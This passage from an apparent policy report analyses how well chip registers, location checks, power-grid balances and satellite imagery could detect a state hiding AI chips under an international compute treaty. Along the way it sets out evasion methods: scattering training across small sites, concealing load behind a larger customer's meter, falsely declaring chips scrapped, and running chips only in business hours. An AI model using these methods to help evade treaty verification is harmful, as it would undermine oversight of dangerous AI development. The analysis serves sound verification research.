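| 1 year | 80,000 | 40,000 | 32,000 |
| 4.5 months | 214,000 | 107,000 | 85,000 |

The number of chips a cheater needs depends more on how long it can train than on utilization, and that time depends on how fast everyone else progresses. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. Parshall calculates the longest run worth starting, in years, as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of those three things. At today's rates the limit is about 4.5 months. Under an agreement that slowed progress as much as MIRI hopes, it would be about 740 days. A successful agreement would therefore reduce the number of chips a cheater needs from about 107,000 to 20,000.

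A significant quantity for chips would thus have to account for both the number of chips and how long they run. At 40% utilization, 10^27 FLOP takes about 40,000 H100-years, which could be 20,000 chips running for two years or 160,000 running for three months.

These figures are for training a model from scratch. Someone who starts with an existing model needs far fewer chips. The MIRI draft bans further training of such models above 10^23 FLOP, which two H100s could reach in two years. No national chip balance could detect a diversion of two chips.

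### Training on scattered chips

A cheater could also split the chips among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training runs on groups of at most 16 H100e, connected by ordinary 100-megabit internet. Each group trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then exchanges compressed updates with the others. The main loss of efficiency comes from averaging the copies, because they drift apart between exchanges.

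The table uses the formula above to compare the cheapest arrangements Rahman found with the number of H100s that would do the same work in one building.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s in one building | Chips in scattered groups | Cost of scattered hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 20 | 32 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | 200 | 544 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | 2,000 | 75,000 | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, scattering the chips makes the hardware about three times as expensive. That arrangement also relies on GH200 chips, and 16 of them have more memory than the MIRI draft allows in an unregistered cluster. With gigabit connections, groups of 16 H100s are enough and stay within the memory limit, and the extra cost falls to about 30%.

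The cost rises steeply at 10^26 FLOP. The cheapest arrangement splits each copy of the model between two groups, which must pass intermediate results over the internet. The model is also too small for the amount of training it gets. Rahman estimates that an efficiently designed model could match its performance with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 400 H100s in one building could perform in two years.

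Parshall reached a much lower number with a modified version of Rahman's simulator and gigabit connections. In that version, 10^26 FLOP takes 298 groups, or about 4,800 chips. For 10^27 FLOP, the result depends almost entirely on memory:

- If every group stays within the MIRI draft's memory limit, the run takes 541,000 chips.
- If the groups have as much memory as they need, it takes 21,000, only slightly more than in one building.

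A state already hiding chips has little reason to comply with a memory limit, although it would have to obtain the extra memory. Inspectors should therefore plan for the lower number. Both simulations are uncertain at this scale because the largest published run of this kind used only 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

Scattering chips makes them harder to find from the air but doesn't hide them from a chip balance, which counts missing chips wherever they are. It is also a less efficient arrangement, so the same amount of computing requires more chips.

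### Comparison with the national balances

The next table divides the smallest detectable diversion in each national balance by five candidate quantities. A ratio above 1 means someone could divert the whole quantity with less than a 95% chance of detection. The first two columns use public estimates, which give detection limits of 920,000 H100e for China and 4.8 million for the United States. The last two assume complete company books with an error of 0.1%, which lowers the limits to 6,000 and 48,000.

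| Quantity that matters (H100e) | China, public estimates | United States, public estimates | China, complete books | United States, complete books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 57,500 | 300,000 | 375 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 920 | 4,800 | 6 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 92 | 480 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| 20,000 | 46 | 240 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 9.2 | 48 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

Public estimates are too uncertain to detect a diversion at any of the thresholds. If China hid 920,000 H100e and could run them all together, it could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in about 16 days. Complete records would be accurate enough to detect a diversion in China at thresholds of 10,000 H100e and above, but in the United States only at 100,000. To detect a diversion of 20,000 H100e from the American stock, inspectors would have to keep their error to about 0.04%. At a threshold of 16 H100e, they would have to account for practically every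 chip.

Diversions of this size have probably already happened. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling into China, 660,000 H100e, is 33 times the 20,000 needed for a 10^27 FLOP run, and the bottom of its range is more than 14 times as many. But the smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and nobody has shown that one organization controls enough of them for such a run.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has published a plan for a US-Chinese agreement, is more optimistic. In *Introducing Plan A*, the group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly from customer records and the size of large data centers. The remaining 1.5% of a stock of 20 million H100e would be 300,000 H100e, or 15 times the number needed for the 10^27 FLOP run.

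### A falling threshold and a growing stock

These ratios tend to get worse over time. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 20,000 H100s today would take about 6,700 in a year and 2,200 in two. Faster chips also reduce the number that must be hidden, since about 8,000 GB200s provide 20,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an agreement would have to keep lowering its compute limit to cover the same capabilities.

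Meanwhile, the world's stock may grow 2.5-fold in 2026. If the percentage error stays the same, the number of chips that inspectors could miss grows 2.5-fold too. Together, the two trends would make the ratio 7.5 times as large in one year, raising the American figure in the table from 240 to 1,800.

An agreement could slow both trends. MIRI's proposal would restrict research on algorithms and track new chips, and Rahman assumes that algorithms would still improve by 50% a year under it. The figure of 20,000 H100s would then fall to about 8,900 in two years, instead of to 2,200.

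### Why a hidden stock might not matter

Hidden chips also become less useful over time. At today's growth rates, better chips, better algorithms and higher spending together increase what a leading developer can do about 14-fold a year. A secret project with a fixed set of chips would soon be far behind, even if it could copy published algorithms. Under the slower growth that MIRI hopes for, the increase would be only about 1.6-fold a year, so hidden chips would stay useful for much longer.

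Power demand makes the largest diversions harder to conceal than the smallest ones that would matter. By Parshall's figures, an H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling. Running 920,000 of them would take about 1.5 gigawatts, which would be very hard to conceal. Running 20,000 would take 32 megawatts, as much as 26,000 American homes use. A single building drawing that much power would still be conspicuous, but a state could divide the chips among many buildings.

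Secret projects also need people and money. Parshall estimates that 130 groups of 16 chips would need at least one or two full-time technicians, and that electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice something unusual. Researchers are scarcer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of experts able to contribute to frontier AI or advanced chips at hundreds to thousands, few enough for governments to monitor. It also notes that large purchases may leave a financial trail. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a combination of methods would make a scattered project highly unlikely to stay secret. These are reasons to expect that someone would discover a project by other means, but they don't make the chip balance more accurate.

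The strongest reason for tolerating a small diversion is that rivals may openly run far more chips, which would make a secret cluster a minor competitor. OpenAI alone used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, 87 times the 20,000 in Parshall's example of a secret cluster. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a national project with about 27 million.

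The strength of this argument depends on what the agreement allows, because inspectors need to catch smaller diversions under a stricter agreement. A hidden 20,000 chips would change little if members could keep running millions of chips on advanced AI, but if the agreement bans training above 10^24 FLOP, those 20,000 chips could perform a training run 1,000 times the legal limit.

### Eight kilograms or four

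Cost also influences nuclear thresholds. The US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's 8 kg, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The IAEA aims to inspect often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits, so adopting the 4 kg threshold would roughly double its inspections. Moore thinks any change would be politically contentious among IAEA members because the agency is chronically short of money. But Moore also argues that if a state can build a weapon with less than 8 kg, the current threshold leaves a gap that the IAEA should recognize and keep under review.

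Changing the threshold does not change how small a diversion inspectors can detect. At Japan's Rokkasho plant, the calculated smallest detectable diversion is 246 kg, which is about 31 significant quantities if each is 8 kg and more than 60 if each is 4 kg. For chips, lowering the threshold from 20,000 to 10,000 H100e would halve the error that inspectors could tolerate in the US inventory accounts, from 0.04% to 0.02%.

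Inspectors also have to choose how often to count chips. With 20,000 H100s, a 10^27 FLOP run takes two years, so a yearly count could expose it halfway through. With 200,000 H100s, the run takes 73 days, and a yearly count could come long after it had finished. Under the MIRI draft, governments would update their chip registers every 90 days, and only a hidden stock of more than about 160,000 H100s could complete the run between two updates.

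The required chance of detection is also a policy choice. Parshall notes that a rational state would cheat only if its chance of being caught were below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). If the state valued a secret AI system at more than 19 times the penalty, even a 95% chance of being caught would not deter it. Inspectors could then aim for a higher chance of detection, or governments could increase the penalty.

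The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100e is an acknowledged compromise, set partly because smaller clusters would be increasingly impractical to find. The draft allows for lowering the limit to 8 if 16 proves too high.

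## Serial-number registers and the chips made before them

To detect a diversion of 20,000 H100e from the American stock, inspectors would need to know the size of that stock to within about 0.04%. Estimates based on revenue or satellite images are far less accurate than that. A register of serial numbers could be accurate enough, but only for chips that enter it at the factory. For chips sold before the register began, inspectors would still depend on estimates from revenue or satellite images.

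### How a register would work

A register replaces an estimated total with a list. Each chip gets an entry when it passes its final test, and the entry stays open until someone proves the chip no longer exists.

| Event | Who reports it | What inspectors compare |
|---|---|---|
| Final test | Packaging or test plant | New identities with the dies and memory stacks used |
| Sale or move | Sender and receiver, separately | The two reports |
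| Periodic count | Operator of the building | Chips in the racks with the list |
| Destruction | Owner and an independent witness | The wreckage with the chip's recorded identity |

A chip's identity should be built into the chip, because a label is easy to move to another one. Some AI chips, including the H100, already contain a secret cryptographic key. A chip can use its key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

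When both sides of a sale report it, inspectors can investigate even a small discrepancy. Suppose a server maker reports sending 10,000 chips and the buyer confirms 9,990. A gap of ten would be too small to distinguish from error in a statistical balance, but in a register it leaves ten open entries, and the server maker remains responsible for those chips until it can explain where they went.

Inspectors would not have to read every serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that they look for a random sample of the listed chips. At a site with 100,000 chips on its list, the sample they need depends on how many are missing:

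| Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 2,950 |
| 16 | 17,100 |

Inspecting a sample of chips works only if the operator can't move chips between visits. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest using cameras and perimeter controls where inspections are infrequent, and housing chips in fewer buildings to make monitoring easier.

### Proposals for a register

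Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible, with less than a year of preparation. New chips would be easier to register, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants make the most advanced ones. Nobody has centrally tracked the millions of chips that already exist.

The most detailed rules are in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Governments would have 120 days to submit a register listing the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of all chips in clusters above 16 H100e. They would have to announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body, whose inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage its parts without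 permission. Monitoring of new chips would begin with the fabrication of memory and logic dies. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

A register can show that a listed chip has disappeared, but not that every chip is on the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats showing that no data centers or large scattered collections of chips are hidden as a separate goal. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people instead of hardware: whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. These three need relatively little preparation, but how well they work is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

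Krawec's Hardware Inventory Report would supply the list for each periodic count. No international body can demand such a report yet, but CNAS (2025) proposed that the US Commerce Department use its existing authority over chips sold abroad to require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of controlled chips. These notices would create the transfer records for a register, but they would not cover chips that stay in the United States or that Chinese companies make.

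### Errors that would remain

If a register is wrong about one chip in 10,000, and the world makes 10 million AI chips a year, about 1,000 new chips a year will have a false or missing entry. Some of these errors would be clerical, but others could hide a diversion.

Late reports are the most ordinary problem. The MIRI draft requires updates every 90 days, and factories making 10 million chips a year would ship about 2.5 million between updates. Inspectors would have to combine the register with transfer notices to know what should be in a building on a given day.

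Repairs can separate a chip from its entry in the register. If a workshop moves a working processor to a new circuit board, a register based on board numbers will show one chip scrapped and another with no recorded origin. Recording the processor and the board separately would solve this. The MIRI draft's ban on salvage would also make it harder to build unregistered boards from the parts of registered ones.

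Chips outside the legal definition never enter the register. The MIRI draft leaves out "loose" chips in groups of up to 16 H100e, on the expectation that few of them will be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered. But 1,250 groups of 16 would contain 20,000 H100e. The draft also suggests that inspectors could recognize AI chips partly by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A definition that relied on HBM could miss Huawei's 950PR, which uses ordinary memory.

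False identities are a greater concern when the adversary is a state. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a leading intelligence service from doing this. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that a treaty needs chips that reveal tampering, not chips that make it impossible. Inspectors rely on IAEA seals to reveal tampering too. But the on-chip features that would help a treaty most are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

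A factory that under-reports its output is the hardest case, because a chip that was never registered will not show up as missing. Inspectors would have to compare finished chips with the dies and memory used, and examine the rejects. Inspections at TSMC would require an arrangement with Taiwan, which is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the United States and the agency. The MIRI draft suggests something similar for chips. For SMIC, China would have to let foreign inspectors into its most advanced factories.

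### What location checks can show

A location check tests whether a chip is roughly at its registered location. In the version that most researchers favor, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 km from the server. Congestion can delay the reply, so a slow one doesn't prove that the chip is far away.

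The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared timed replies with physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating chips. Only timed replies and physical inspections met its standards for verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

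The method is currently accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to tell neighboring data centers apart, or to reliably separate Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border in mainland China. A location check also can't show who is using a chip, so it would not reveal a customer in China renting servers in Malaysia.

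A chip also cannot reply while it is switched off. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or in warehouses. Amazon's racks waiting for electricity would fail to reply, just as smuggled ones would. If 1% of 5 million honestly held chips were off on the day of a check, inspectors would have 50,000 missing replies to explain. Avellar suggests using timed replies as a first check, then asking for a video tour or sending an inspector where something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an operator could stage it or fake the feed with AI.

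Location checks work best with a register, because a chip's location can reveal a diversion only if someone knows where the chip should be. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended combining the two. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* similarly recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after several resales. Otherwise each seller could assume that the next owner was responsible for tracking it. In Megaspeed's case, Nvidia's count of the chips bought through its partners was 50,000 too low, which shows how easily records split among private companies can be wrong.

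For a chip balance, location checks would mostly shorten the time between a diversion and its discovery, but they would not find a chip that was never in the register.

### American law and practice in late 2026

US law does not require a register or location checks. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act would be part of an amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill. Negotiations were still under way in mid-November, and a final text was expected in December.

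The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), Commerce could choose either location software or "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as the mechanism. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out that periodic visits need not be random or unannounced, so a cheater could prepare for them. The alleged use of replica servers in the Supermicro case supports this concern.

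As worded, the bill would not cover chips in the United States, which has most of the world's stock. It also does not seem to cover chips already abroad unless someone moves or resells them. It could produce a partial register of new exports, but not a national inventory.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-check requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

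For now, Commerce looks for diverted chips using trade and license data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These trackers work even when the chips are switched off, but officials can use them only on selected shipments. Avellar notes that the bureau responsible for export controls has a small budget and outdated technology, and that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would not fully meet its needs. Independent auditors could do some of the work, but the United States has no system for accrediting them.

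On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, though the law did not yet require it. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to US auditors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official partners.

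The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which models it covers or what happens to operators that refuse. Nvidia says the signed reports the tool relies on work only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. That excludes the 4 million older Hopper chips Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025.

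### The opening inventory

Chips made before a register began are its main weakness. Inspectors can count and register the ones that owners declare, but only an outside estimate of the total can reveal any that owners hid.

Suppose a register starts when the world has 20 million AI chips, and the estimate of that number has a standard error of 5%, or 1 million. The chips are evenly spread in age and last five years, so 4 million retire each year. Factories add 10 million new chips a year, which the register records with an error of 0.01%, shared across all years. The table gives the smallest detectable diversion under the 3.29 rule, in chips and as a share of the whole stock.

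| Years after the start | Older chips | New chips | If hidden chips wear out on schedule | If hidden chips keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 0 | 3.3 million (16%) | 3.3 million (16%) |
| 1 | 16 million | 10 million | 2.6 million (10%) | 3.3 million (13%) |
| 2 | 12 million | 20 million | 2.0 million (6.2%) | 3.3 million (10%) |
| 3 | 8 million | 30 million | 1.3 million (3.5%) | 3.3 million (8.7%) |
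| 4 | 4 million | 40 million | 660,000 (1.5%) | 3.3 million (7.5%) |
| 5 | 0 | 50 million | 16,000 (0.03%) | 3.3 million (6.6%) |

If hidden chips wear out as quickly as declared ones, the smallest detectable diversion falls by a fifth of its original value each year, then drops sharply when the last old chips retire. It does not fall below 20,000 chips until the fifth year. In the first four years, the new chips contribute almost nothing to the error, so tracking them ten times as accurately would not noticeably reduce the smallest detectable diversion.

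Inspectors learn nothing more about the opening stock during those five years. The limit falls only because hidden chips stop working, and a state could delay that by keeping them in storage or running them for longer. In the last column, the diversion that inspectors could miss never shrinks in absolute terms, and its share of the stock falls only because the stock grows.

The share also depends on production. If an agreement allowed factories to make only 4 million chips a year, enough to replace the old ones, the limit after four years would still be about 660,000 chips, but that would be 3.3% of the stock instead of 1.5%.

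### Chips reported as scrapped

Better sales records would reduce the 5% error but not eliminate it, because a country could claim that some of its chips no longer existed when the register began. Suppose manufacturers' ledgers prove that a country received exactly 1 million chips. It declares 930,000 and says the other 70,000 failed or went to scrap dealers years ago. Inspectors have no wreckage with which to check this claim.

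They could compare the claim with normal losses. If they expected 5% of the chips to be gone, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, they would raise an alarm only if the state claimed to have lost more than about 75,000. The claim of 70,000 would pass, even if the state had lost 50,000 chips and hidden the other 20,000. The smallest detectable diversion would be about 49,000 chips, even with an exact sales figure. For the 20 million chips in the model, perfect sales ledgers would lower the starting limit from 3.3 million to about 1 million.

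False scrapping could continue after the register began. In the model, a country responsible for a tenth of the world's retirements would retire 400,000 older chips a year. If it kept 5% of them, it would gain 20,000 a year. Older chips suit this because inspectors expect them to be retired and because their identities are usually harder to verify electronically.

Inspectors could prevent this by witnessing the destruction of retired chips, but if 4 million chips were retired a year, they would have to confirm the destruction of about 11,000 a day worldwide. They could reduce the work by checking the identities of only a random sample of the chips that owners had stored under seal.

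A state would also have time to hide chips before its first declaration. The MIRI draft considers a staged start, in which governments declare sites above 100,000 H100e within ten days and those above 10,000 H100e in the following 30 days. Inspectors could then start with the buildings that are easiest to find, but the draft acknowledges that a staged start might give states more opportunities to set up secret data centers.

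### How inspectors tested South Africa's declaration

Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in South Africa, which joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA its opening inventory that October. Until early 1990, South Africa had run a pilot plant that enriched uranium to weapons grade. Inspectors could measure the uranium it declared, but those measurements could not show whether it had kept some back.

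They therefore worked out how much the plant could have produced, using years of operating and accounting records to trace how much uranium had entered, what had come out, and when the plant had been out of service. The uranium-235 figures did not balance at first. One important uncertainty was how much uranium-235 remained in the depleted uranium the plant had left behind. That material still existed, so the estimates did not have to rely on records alone.

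In March 1993, while this work was under way, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. The IAEA extended its investigation to the weapons program. Later that year it concluded that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the declaration. The reconstruction had its own margin of error, so the finding did not prove that every kilogram was accounted for.

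South Africa also cooperated unusually well, allowing inspectors to visit sites that it had not declared. In its initial declaration in 1992, North Korea reported separating a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When inspectors asked to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused.

Most countries buy their chips abroad, so inspectors could check their declarations against foreign records. Nuclear inspectors lacked this advantage in South Africa, which produced both the uranium and the records. But old chips leave less physical evidence than nuclear material does. Inspectors can tell from traces in a plutonium sample when it was separated, but examining a declared chip would not show them how many others its owner has hidden.

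Serial numbers might provide some. If a factory numbers its chips in order, inspectors can estimate its output from a random sample of the numbers, as Allied statisticians did with German tanks in the Second World War. With k numbers in the sample and m the highest of them, the estimate is:

total produced ≈ m × (1 + 1/k) − 1

If inspectors read 1,000 serial numbers and the highest was 999,000, they would estimate that the factory had made about 1 million chips, with a standard error of about 0.1%. This estimate would be far more accurate than dividing revenue by price, but it would not show who held the chips missing from the declarations. It would also fail if the factory skipped numbers, or if a state hid its most recent chips and so kept the highest numbers out of the sample.

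### Which chip records still exist

The records most like those of the South African plant are spread among many companies, and some have no fixed storage period.

| Record | What it could show | How long companies must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Export files | Model, quantity, buyer and destination | Five years under US export rules |
| Sales ledgers | Quantities and payments | Ten years in Taiwan, 30 in China |
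| Factory test logs | Every chip that passed or failed | Usually up to the company |
| Warranty and repair files | Serial number and holder at the time of a claim | Usually up to the company |
| Driver and software data | That a chip was running, and perhaps where | Usually up to the company, if it collects any |

Factory test logs would be the most valuable, because they record chips before anyone has sold them. Comparing the logs with export files could show which serial numbers went to which first buyer. Warranty files would cover a smaller and biased sample, since most chips never need a claim and holders of smuggled chips have reason to avoid filing one. Software data also misses some chips, because an operator can keep its servers off the public internet.

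Ledgers also often lack the detail inspectors would need. An invoice might record 500 servers without listing the chips inside them. Only the server maker could then connect the sale to serial numbers. If that company had gone out of business or deleted its production files, inspectors could not determine which chips the buyer had received.

US law requires companies to keep export files for only five years, counted from the export, or from a later re-export or other end to the transaction that the exporter knows about. Nvidia was already shipping the A100 in May 2020, so companies could lawfully have begun discarding its earliest export files by the end of May 2025. The H100 began shipping in the fall of 2022, so its first files will reach five years in late 2027. Governments could order companies to keep these files and their factory test logs before negotiating any agreement on chips.

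## Checking the count against electricity use and satellite images

Where companies have discarded the records of older chips, inspectors can still look for the chips. A running chip uses electricity and gives off heat even if no register lists it, so meters and satellite images provide evidence that doesn't depend on sales ledgers or estimated prices. Analysts already use power consumption to estimate how many chips a declared data center holds, but here the aim is to find undeclared data centers.

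### The energy balance

In a November 2026 study of the US power grid, Parshall looks for sites as small as 16 H100s, the largest group that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. During training, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, or 16 kW in all. Cooling adds 30 to 110%. Parshall assumes 60%, which brings the total to 26 kW, about as much as 20 American homes use. An air-cooled server with eight newer Blackwell chips needs only about 18 kW to provide slightly more computing power.

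Electricity flows from power plants to substations, then along local lines called feeders to customers. Meters along the way should agree once engineers allow for losses:

unexplained load = power entering an area − power on customers' meters − expected losses

The formula for material unaccounted for can be applied to electricity, with kilowatts in place of kilograms. Suppose a line delivers 2,000 kW, the customers' meters add up to 1,920 kW, and engineers expect wires and transformers to lose 50 kW as heat. The remaining 30 kW is about what a 16-chip site would use.

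Parshall tried the method on meter readings from the California Institute of Technology campus. Two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, 25 times better than their rated accuracy. The meters are therefore precise enough to show a 26 kW change, but other equipment also switches on and off. At a substation meter measuring a load of about 1 MW, ordinary daytime changes reached 30 to 53 kW, enough to mask a 16-chip site starting up.

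Subtracting the readings from individual buildings' meters removed much of this variation. The unexplained load then typically fluctuated by 3.6 to 5.3 kW, so a 26 kW jump was five to seven times the usual noise. But even when readings were averaged over a minute or two, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 19 to 24 kW about once a day, so an alarm set just above that level would have little margin.

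The Caltech test could also detect only changes in unmetered load. Parshall fitted a constant of about 77 kW to represent transformer losses, and any steady unmetered load would have been part of that constant. Three 16-chip sites together use about that much. A site already running when monitoring began would show up only when it stopped or restarted. The Karlsruhe method for plutonium had the same weakness, because it needed a period without diversion at the start.

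Nobody has yet measured how well this works on an ordinary feeder, which may serve more than 1,000 customers whose meters record only every 15 minutes or every hour, rather than every second as the Caltech meters did.

### A site's own meter or a larger customer's

The energy balance detects only unmetered electricity use. If a hidden data center's electricity is metered, its consumption appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out.

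| How the site gets grid power | Energy balance | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It bypasses the meter | Shows a gap | Signs of tampering |
| It has its own meter | Shows no gap | High, steady use day and night |
| It shares a larger customer's meter | Shows no gap | A rise in that customer's use |

A training site with its own meter stands out by its high load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. It runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1, while a typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging 50 kW or more, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held for the roughly 943,000 American commercial buildings that average at least 25 kW, about 7,000 ordinary buildings would look like hidden training sites. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings,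 so the true number could be quite different.

An operator could run the chips only during business hours to imitate an ordinary customer. Each chip would then do roughly half as much computing, so the operator would need about twice as many to do the same work.

Chips are easier to hide behind a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes that a site would go unnoticed if it used less than a fifth of its host's average load, and would always be noticed if it used more. On that basis, Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips. The second assumption is optimistic. Parshall added a simulated 16-chip site to the records of 804 real meters and flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. Weighted to match American customers, the results show that this simple test missed 17 to 26% of sites that used more than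 a fifth of their host's load.

Faster measurements might help, because training makes a chip's power use rise and fall with each step, every 10 to 16 seconds in the jobs Parshall examined. A detector found this pulse in almost every hour of data when a simulated site drew all its power from one of a line's three wires, but ordinary variation mostly hid it when the site spread its load evenly over all three. False alarms would also be a serious problem, since one a day on each of America's 200,000 feeders would come to about 6 million a month.

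### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

The largest real test of an energy balance comes from British Columbia, where by the early 2010s cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh of electricity a year from the utility BC Hydro. That is an average of 97 MW, enough to run about 60,000 H100s. The theft equaled 1.6% of the utility's sales and was easy to mistake for ordinary grid losses, which were several times larger.

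BC Hydro installed smart meters and compared their readings with those from about 9,000 measurement points on its lines and transformers. Where the totals didn't match, it sent staff to investigate. The utility says its smart-meter program cut theft by more than 80%. The comparisons can explain only part of that drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro didn't begin comparing totals for whole feeders until about 2015.

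Parshall compares a grower's site with 16 H100s, but the chips' power use is closest to that of the lights alone, which used 20 to 32 kW. With ventilation and cooling, a whole site may have used two to three times as much power as the chips would. The remaining 20% of electricity theft averaged about 19 MW, enough to power 12,000 H100s.

Balancing each feeder separately matters because a small percentage error across a whole utility can hide many chips. Parshall cites a British estimate that yearly loss figures are uncertain by 0.15 to 0.3% of the electricity distributed. If that is one standard error, the 3.29 rule gives these limits:

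| Area | Average load | Smallest detectable hidden load | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utility the size of BC Hydro | 6,050 MW | 30 to 60 MW | 19,000 to 37,000 |
| One feeder | 6 MW | 30 to 60 kW | 19 to 37 |

The figures for one feeder are probably too favorable, since errors that cancel across a province may not cancel on a single feeder. Based on the utility's figures, a province-wide electricity balance could miss the roughly 20,000 chips needed for a 10^27 FLOP training run.

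A utility also has a financial reason to investigate electricity theft, but it has none to look for a hidden data center whose operator pays the bills, so a regulator would have to order the search.

### Off-grid power and falsified meter data

Parshall leaves out off-grid sites, which run on their own generators and would not appear on any utility meter. Parshall also assumes that inspectors can trust the meter readings. That is reasonable for a government looking for a private company's hidden chips, but a state hiding its own chips could falsify or withhold the data. Foreign inspectors would need their own meters, or access to enough of the grid to check the official ones.

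A large factory with its own power plant would hide the chips less completely. About 50 American industrial sites use so much electricity that 20,000 H100s would take up no more than a fifth of their load, and about half of that electricity comes from their own generators. A factory could free up 32 MW for the chips by making less of its product or selling less power to the grid, but either change would show up in production statistics or the grid operator's accounts.

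Large generators are also visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes aerial photographs from 2025 that showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis, when the company had permission for only 15.

### What satellites can find

Satellites can photograph a country without its cooperation. As with known data centers, analysts look for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why this becomes harder as sites shrink:

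| Size of site | Typical cooling equipment | Why it does or doesn't stand out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 H100e | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar ones |

The main test of this reasoning is a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Four sites are too few to establish a limit, because a method that normally found half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

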